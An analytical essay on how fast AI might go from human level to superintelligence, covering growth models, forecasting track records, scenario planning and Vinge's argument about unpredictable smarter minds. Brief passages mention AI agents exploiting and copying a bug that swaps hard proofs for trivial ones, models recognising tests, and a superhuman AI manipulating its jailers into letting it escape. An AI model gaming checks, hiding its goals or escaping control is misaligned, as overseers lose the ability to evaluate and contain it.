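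Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth as much computing power as the largest training run. A company with a fixed stock of computers could then run about the same number of tests each year however good its software became, because more efficient software improves the tests and the largest run equally. Even a million AI researchers would have to share the same machines. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone couldn't produce an explosion under those conditions. If small tests of a fixed size are good enough, this limit mostly disappears. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, but some methods that work at small scale fail at large scale, and outsiders lack the data to determine how often.

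Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. AI systems can also generate their own training material, which works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Training a model repeatedly on its own unchecked output can make it worse. Answers in AI research are fairly easy to check, because an AI system can try a change to a training program and measure what happens. Checking is harder in biology, where many answers have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

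Training runs can take three months or more, so the three-month floor in the example above is realistic for companies that train each new system from scratch. They might get below it by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by finding methods that reach the same capability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

### Before AI does all the research

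The standard model starts with full automation, but people still do part of the work, and some tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time. How much this would slow progress depends on whether extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. If it can't, Amdahl's law applies, and AI that did 90 percent of research tasks at unlimited speed would raise total output at most tenfold. In Tadepalli's baseline, which allows some substitution between tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

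Tadepalli objects to the standard model because it lumps all research labour together, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a star of the field. In Tadepalli's version, an explosion requires AI both to take over new tasks fast enough and to get cheaper to run fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but doesn't take over new tasks fast enough, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it takes over tasks but doesn't get cheaper fast enough, the company spreads a fixed stock of computers over more and more tasks and gains little. Each requirement has its own version of r, and the lower one governs progress.

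For the cost of running AI, the estimate of 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Efficiency has been growing at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold, and research staff at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. For taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

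If this is right, tasks that are hard to automate are less of an obstacle than the cost of running enough AI researchers. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model also omits computing power for experiments, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues supports the point about tasks. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

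Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

(return to research effort) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

Estimates from past data put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

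They then compare this with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and the fourfold figure is itself probably too high. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required about a ninefold gain. The twelvefold gain in Anthropic's October polls would exceed that, but those polls are poor evidence and concern newer models, which presumably also score higher on the index. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

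Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how that could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would stop. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

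An outside observer would find it hard to tell a short spurt of progress from the start of a longer one. Two researchers who cowrote the paper say in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Four routes to superintelligence

The discussion so far covers only improvements to software, with the stock of computers held fixed. Genewein and colleagues describe this kind of loop as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and expect progress on several at once.

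The most predictable route is to keep scaling up. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. These multiply to about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". If that continued for three years after the first human-level AI, the same share of the world's computers could run a thousand times as many copies of it. The obstacles are data, money, energy, chips and the time large systems spend moving information between processors. Revenue from AI can ease several of these by paying for more computers, but building factories and power stations takes years.

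The second route is to find a new approach, which some abilities may require. Current models, for example, mostly stop learning once their training ends, and a system that kept learning on the job might be very different. It is hard to predict from past trends when such breakthroughs will come. Research may also get harder as the field matures, although AI systems below human level could help with it.

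Superintelligence might also emerge from a group. A research institute can solve problems that no member could solve alone, and many human-level AI systems might do the same while communicating far faster than people can. But human organisations benefit from members with different skills and knowledge, and it isn't clear how much a group gains if its members are all copies of one model. Mistakes can also spread quickly through a group. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures when one found a bug that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, though some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers.

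The last route is recursive self-improvement. AI systems can improve their successors by writing better code, producing better training data, or dividing work more efficiently to free up resources. The DeepMind report treats evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers. The loop can improve only what somebody can measure, and nobody has a test of general ability that still works on systems more capable than the people who wrote it. If the tests fall behind, the loop might stall, or it might make systems better at passing flawed tests rather than more capable in general.

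Governments or companies could also slow any of the four routes on purpose. Competition between them pushes the other way.

### Arguments against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on an implausible assumption about growth. Ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical systems run into limits, so anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs strong evidence for it. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption, and expect growth in any explosion to level off in an S-shaped curve.

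Thorstad is right that the evidence is thin, but even a short explosion could matter. On the figures Chan and colleagues use, progress is ten times as fast once efficiency has doubled eight or nine times, a gain of less than 500-fold. Anyone arguing from limits would have to show that the curve flattens before that point, and nobody knows where it flattens.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a different argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that science as a whole already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially, yet he sees roughly steady progress rather than an explosion. He also holds that intelligence depends heavily on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone would have limited effect.

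Whether progress is "steady" depends on the scale used to measure it, however. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in a roughly straight line on Elo, the usual rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Also, no past scientific discovery could multiply the number of scientists within days. These replies weaken Chollet's comparison but don't show that AI would behave differently. They leave the point about environments unanswered, because AI systems will still need to learn things from the physical world, which they can do only as fast as events there unfold.

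Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, develops a related worry that the report calls the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that people have already worked out. A model trained on an equally large library of writing from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. If AI can't form new concepts from raw observation, each system might level off near the best human thinking. AI has now gone beyond what people have found in mathematics, including with a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This doesn't show that AI can form new concepts from observation, because a new proof can use old concepts and be checked without a laboratory.

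Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that an intelligence explosion stays narrow, which seems more likely than any of these. To keep the loop going, AI only has to get better at improving algorithms. It could do that very quickly without improving as much at work where success is harder to check, such as running a company or choosing a good research question. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing power would give current designs every intellectual skill. In that case, an intelligence explosion could happen by some measures and the interval would still continue, because a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything.

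### From growth rates to years

The models describe the efficiency of software, but nobody knows how much more efficient a superintelligence would have to be than the first human-level AI. The table therefore shows how long the models predict thousandfold and millionfold gains in efficiency would take, assuming that computing power stays fixed and AI does all the research from the start.

| Assumptions | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
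|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01, first doubling in 4.5 months (Chan and colleagues) | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than three months | 2.7 years | 5.2 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, starting at threefold a year | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| λ = β, steady at threefold a year | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6, starting at threefold a year | 14 years | 68 years |

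In the first row, the distance to superintelligence hardly affects the length of the interval, because the second thousandfold gain takes about a month. That is also the least believable part of the table, since a large training run takes longer than a month today. If each doubling takes at least three months, the distance matters again. In the last row it matters a great deal, and over periods that long, growth in computing power would probably affect the outcome more than software would.

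The gain required might be small. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and that a day's work by one AI researcher takes about 500,000 tokens. If AI matched top researchers at today's running costs, one company could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The definition of superintelligence uses a comparison group of only tens of thousands of experts.

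Human-level AI would first have to get from the level of a typical person to that of an expert in nearly every field, and there is no good estimate of how long that would take. After that, the rest of the interval might be very short if copies of the AI could work together as well as people do. But if the copies all shared the same blind spots, even a millionfold gain in efficiency might not be enough to produce far smarter successors.

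## How well this transition can be forecast

In the growth models, a millionfold gain in AI efficiency comes 1.6 to 68 years after AI takes over all the research, depending on the assumptions. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to rely partly on forecasters' judgement. Some forecasters published dated predictions long enough ago that readers can now check them.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has one of the longer forecasting records. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The forecasters grade their own predictions, and any such score depends on how hard the questions were. Even so, getting about half of one-year questions right is a modest basis for trusting forecasts that extend to the arrival of AI far smarter than humans.

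### Surveys of researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI specialists for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asking when human-level AI would arrive and how soon superintelligence would follow. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They put the chance of superintelligence at 10 percent within two years after machines reached that level, and 75 percent within thirty.

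Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer in a single year. The corresponding date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

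Nobody can check these dates yet, but the answers depend so much on the wording of the question that they are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. They are probably even weaker evidence about how long it will take to get from there to far smarter successors.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed public forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a story in which a fictional company automates its coding in early 2027 and then builds superintelligence within the year. The story includes enough numbers for people to compare it with events.

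In the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, 2027 was the most likely single year, but not more likely than not. The medians, the dates by which the forecasters gave even odds, were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less, and still have a median of 2030. Newspapers confused the two, as the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

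*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, puts progress on the measurable items at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had a model scoring 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. Respondents to a 2025 survey also overestimated progress, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They expected a score of 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 81 percent.

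Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecasts. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario, and the survey's respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

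By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also recorded some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had barely moved.

Meanwhile, the authors kept changing their forecasts of what was still to come. The table includes two milestones. An AI company reaches "full coding automation" when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when, roughly, it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

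| Date of revision | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | 3 to 5 years later than in the earlier model |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: about the end of 2028 to 2027. Lifland: about 2030 to 2027 |

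The December change, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), came largely from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The April change had more to do with new evidence. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models were handling longer tasks than expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, so much that he cut his estimate of the task length AI must handle to automate all coding from three years to one.

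The largest change followed METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

The authors think the model was wrong, though they have not worked out why. A single event with a 4 percent chance doesn't prove it, since such events do happen. In August they had been somewhat reassured that three ways of forecasting full coding automation, based on task lengths, revenue and coders' productivity, gave similar dates, but they admitted that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. Agreement between methods is less reassuring when the same people choose the inputs for all of them.

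The November forecast also inherits the weaknesses of the METR study, whose most informative evidence is not public. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Extrapolating task lengths

Much of this forecasting started from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can do, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario, extended the trend in those measurements to the point where AI codes better than people do.

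METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete has been useful for short-range forecasting, but it has underestimated the pace of progress. When METR published it in March 2025, task length was doubling about every seven months, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half. Another year at that rate would have brought task length to about five hours. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, as it would have if task length had doubled every four months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two models in a row were well above a forecaster's expectations over the same months, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations again.

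The choice of doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or a little over seven doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach year-long tasks in the second half of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, and in mid-2030 if each takes seven.

All these lengths are for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that it fell to 27 minutes when the model had to succeed 80 percent of the time. The test had very few long tasks, so the upper end of the 50 percent estimate was more than 20 hours. Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full coding automation, and the AI Futures Project concedes that no such length may exist.

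Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend is misleading even about the present. Tests like METR's favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which the tasks AI completes are much shorter than in those tests. The length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the extrapolations or *AI 2027* would predict.

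That is a serious objection to using the chart to measure how much work AI can take over, but a weaker one to using it to forecast other test scores. Forecasts of the interval depend on how well AI does real research, so the data showing weaker performance may be more relevant.

### Surprises in speed

Some of the changes in 2026 were too abrupt for trend lines to help much. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March. At the time, people could solve every puzzle environment in it, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

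Progress in mathematics was just as sudden. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) lists the 100 most-discussed open problems and counts 32 resolved in six months. The previous record for a full year was four, so a forecaster working from history would have expected perhaps two in six months.

The speed of AI research surprised people who study it professionally. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had thought about the question in detail, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is well below METR's central figure for Anthropic. METR's own staff had not expected much acceleration either.

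Forecasts made in early 2025 mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, and those made in early 2026 mostly predicted slower progress, so no simple correction would have fixed both. Progress has also been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which makes it poor evidence about tasks such as choosing what to research.

### What researchers expect, and why they differ

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, were more interested in researchers' reasons than in the dates they predicted. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four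 had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

The interviewees agreed on a good deal. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the others. Seventeen expected roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

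Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement of existing methods, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance.

Interviewees on each side explained the other side's view. People at the companies had watched earlier objections fail repeatedly, and said their managers encouraged them to talk about recursive self-improvement. But people who already believe in fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the companies have investors to impress. In universities, interviewees said, scepticism is part of the culture, and someone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Both groups have reasons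 to lean the way they do, as well as information the other lacks.

Events since then have fit the company researchers' expectations better, at least in coding and mathematics. But nearly all the progress in those fields has been on problems people had already posed, so it doesn't settle the academics' main point.

The interviews are more useful for learning what the arguments are than for estimating how common each view is. Only one in seven of the people invited agreed to take part, and many of those who did had already thought hard about the subject. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts.

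### Why the errors grow

Even a forecaster with the right model would have trouble, because small errors in its inputs become large errors in the date. In the standard growth model, the time until progress is ten times as fast depends on the starting growth rate, g, and on the gap between λ (how much extra labour helps) and β (how fast ideas get harder to find):

T = 0.9 / ((λ − β) × g)

The 0.9 is there because 1/g falls by λ − β each year and must fall by nine-tenths of its starting value in total. As before, the table assumes that efficiency initially triples every year.

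| λ − β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 years |
| 0.2 | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 | 8.2 years |
| 0 | Never |

Equal steps between the rows produce unequal differences in time. Going from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 1.4 years, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 4.1 years. The last step eliminates the acceleration.

The forecast depends on the difference between two numbers, λ and β, and nobody knows either one well. Suppose the best estimates are 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, and each could be off by 0.1 in either direction. The difference could then be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the forecast anything from two years to never. Historical data on AI research are far too imprecise to rule out errors of that size.

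The table also shows why a forecaster's most likely year can come well before the median. An error of 0.1 in λ − β moves the date 1.4 years earlier or 4.1 years later, depending on its direction. Even symmetrical uncertainty about λ − β therefore gives the date a long late tail.

The starting pace matters too, because T halves when g doubles. METR's range for Anthropic is a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If that range applied to g, the 4.1 years in the table would fall to between 1.4 and 3.2 years.

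Forecasting is also harder if progress speeds up, because a five-year forecast then has to cover more than the five years' worth of change people tend to expect. If progress continues at today's pace for three years and then runs ten times as fast for two, those five years contain 23 years of progress at today's pace, so forecasting them is in effect forecasting 23 years ahead. In the row of the table where λ − β is 0.2, the first 4.1 years contain about ten and a half years of progress.

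A mild version of this has already happened at Anthropic. According to a METR measure quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a one-year forecast made in October 2025 about the company's models had to cover two years' worth of progress.

If progress slows down, forecasting becomes easier, because five calendar years then bring less than five years' worth of change at the earlier pace. Forecasts are therefore least reliable when progress is fastest, which is also when people would have the least time to correct them.

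### Conditional forecasts and early indicators

A forecast can be more useful if it states a condition. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were not allowing for them. Stating the condition separates the technical question of how fast AI could develop from the political question of whether to slow it down. People who might slow it down need an answer to the technical question before they can decide.

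Lifland and colleagues also made forecasts conditional on specific evidence. They ran their model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the median date moved later. A reader who doubts METR's estimate can therefore discard the result that depends on it.

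However, a conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition is met. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. If companies do, nobody will find out whether the forecasts that assumed full speed were right.

Early indicators avoid some of these problems, since they require no date. Field and colleagues asked what evidence would change their interviewees' minds, and the suggestions included:

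- 10,000 lines of AI-written code with no mistakes;
- an AI that trains a small language model almost unaided;
- a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity;
- tasks that take a person 40 hours;
- better scores at judging research ideas in fields a model had not trained on.

The last may be the most informative, because people have kept their clearest advantage in research judgement. In August the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at such judgement, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

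Indicators can fail when people need them. In the spring, METR found that Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure, so AI might pass the 40-hour mark without anyone measuring it. Companies may also keep their best research systems to themselves. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on this, half expected companies to do so and a fifth expected public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, which doesn't match the paper's results.) METR did get access to a company and saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

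Forecasts are easier to judge when people decide beforehand what each result would mean. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. So far it rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets a similar test by forecasting that Anthropic's prediction will have been clearly falsified by the middle of 2027.

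### Scenarios, and the charge of false precision

When dates are this uncertain, planners can work from a set of possible futures instead, and Anthropic describes three. In the first, progress stalls, either because good research judgement requires a new idea or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI research, which makes the organisations that use it far more productive, but people still choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its successors without people, and the supply of computing power determines the pace. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely and that the world is probably heading for the second. It also warns that people may never manage to build the tools they would need to find out which future they are heading for.

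If AI progress stalled, there would still be a great deal to plan for, because companies have barely begun to use existing AI. Which of the other two scenarios happens depends largely on whether AI acquires research judgement, so this indicator deserves close attention.

Critics complain that more detailed scenarios make guesswork look precise. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and wrote that the future would almost certainly not go as it described. Even if each of a story's ten independent details is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is only about 11 percent. Vivid detail can also make a story feel more likely, even though adding details generally makes it less likely. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* influenced American policy. A graph that the *AI 2027* team had shared to illustrate its forecast turned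 out to contain an error.

AI 2027's authors accept that the scenario as a whole was unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that working through a specific one is valuable even if it probably won't happen. The gradings support this, because it was possible to calculate that events were running at 65 percent of the forecast's pace only because the forecast gave numbers.

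That is a good defence of writing scenarios, but not of publishing a single one with a year in the title. Readers took the year as the prediction, and most of them were never going to see a note about medians added seven months later. Marcus was also overconfident when he wrote flatly in November 2025 that human-level AI was not coming in 2027. A year later, the people who wrote the scenario think AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. Neither claim has been settled yet.

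### Plans that tolerate being wrong

Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the right model. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed that planners facing deep uncertainty look for a strategy that does tolerably well across many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

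One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between how well a plan does in some future and how well the best plan would have done in that future. Suppose a government is deciding how to staff an AI inspectorate. The scores below, out of ten, are invented to show the method.

| Plan | Progress stalls | People direct, AI does most of the work | AI builds its successors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
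| Wait until 2030 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Spend the whole budget in 2027 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Hire a small team now and hold money back to expand it | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Waiting is best if progress stalls, but its regret is 6 if AI builds its successors alone. Spending everything in 2027 has a regret of 7 if progress stalls. The small team's regret is never above 2, so it is the best choice by this standard, even if people disagree about how likely each future is. They still have to agree on the scores, which may be just as hard, and the method can't protect against a future left out of the table.

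Mowshowitz reaches much the same conclusion without the arithmetic: a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the decisive events come later. He also writes that he has not seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives in 2027. If he is right, every score in the last column of a real table would be low, and the most valuable plans would be those that make arrival in 2027 less likely.

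## Whether people can predict what a smarter system will do

To evaluate a plan for a future with superintelligence, planners have to guess what the superintelligence would do. According to an old argument, they can't. Vernor Vinge encountered it when he submitted a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor, John Campbell, replied that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the letter.

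*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extended the editor's point from fiction to forecasting. Vinge reported that writers who tried to work out what technology might do increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now it looked close. He concluded that people would have to discard their models when greater-than-human intelligence arrived. His paper relies mostly on analogies, such as the gap between humans and other animals, and leaves out the premise that would make the conclusion follow. That premise, which Arbital calls "Vinge's Principle", is that people can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because if they could, they would be that smart themselves.

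With that premise added, the argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who could predict a mind's every choice could make the same choices, and so would be at least as capable.
2. People are less capable than a smarter mind, by definition.
3. People therefore can't predict a smarter mind's every choice.
4. Once smarter minds exist, their choices will shape most of what happens.
5. People therefore can't predict what happens after that.

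Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, makes it plausible that people can't predict exactly what a smarter system will do. Anyone who could predict its moves could have beaten Kasparov by playing them. Its programmers couldn't have beaten him, so when they made the program better at chess than they were, they gave up the ability to predict its moves.

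Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the objection that somebody could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact move without being any good at chess. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The first step therefore holds only for predictions that arrive in time to be useful. Developers can avoid the delay by watching a second copy of a system run, but they learn only how it behaves in situations they can reproduce, and recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

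The second step is true by definition, but systems can be smarter in different ways. Vinge calls a human-level mind that has been sped up "weakly superhuman". At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, but people could still follow its reasoning afterwards, given enough time. A "strongly superhuman" mind would be better in some way that extra speed can't provide. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, people might never understand a strongly superhuman mind, however long they had.

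The argument's main weakness is its last step, because people who can't predict every choice may still predict some of them, or predict where they lead. Vinge does this himself when he argues that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. He imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape, though he doesn't know what the advice would be.

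Some researchers still talk as if nobody can foresee what follows rapid self-improvement. One scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that it was an "event horizon" and that they couldn't see past it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more narrowly in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's specific actions. His claim includes step 3 but not step 5.

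### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished between predicting an agent's actions and predicting their outcome. In his example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that they will arrive, because the visitor knows that the friend wants to get there and drives well enough.

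Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how the unpredictability of a smarter system differs from ordinary randomness. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down how likely each legal move seems. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The opponent is equally uncertain about the next move of either program, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason the opponent missed.

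A reasoner with unlimited computing power could use the probabilities of the moves to work out how each game would probably end. People can't do this, so knowing a player's skill gives them information that their guesses about its moves don't contain.

Chess ratings put numbers on that information. On the Elo scale, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

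A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The stronger player's expected score, E, is 0.76 with a gap of 200 points and 0.91 with a gap of 400. At 800 points the exponent is −2, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games. As the gap widens, the result becomes more certain even though the weaker player understands the moves less.

### What the chess example takes for granted

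This works because everyone knows what the stronger player wants, the rules stay the same, and past games show how large the gap in skill is. A government dealing with a superintelligence might have none of these advantages.

Suppose the stronger player has secretly bet on losing. The rating gap is still 800 points, but the weaker player's expected score is now close to 1 instead of 0.01. Greater skill makes a player more likely to get the outcome it wants, but an observer who doesn't know the player's goal can't predict which outcome that will be.

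Observers can still learn something from how a system works. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Engineers might recognise that it transports energy efficiently, and infer that something intelligent built it, without knowing what the energy was for. If a system's actions have repeatedly had the same effect, that effect may well be its goal.

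Fixed rules matter just as much. A chess program can only output moves, so it can't bribe the referee. Even perfect play achieves little in a small enough game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the game. In the open world, nobody has a full list of the actions a system could take.

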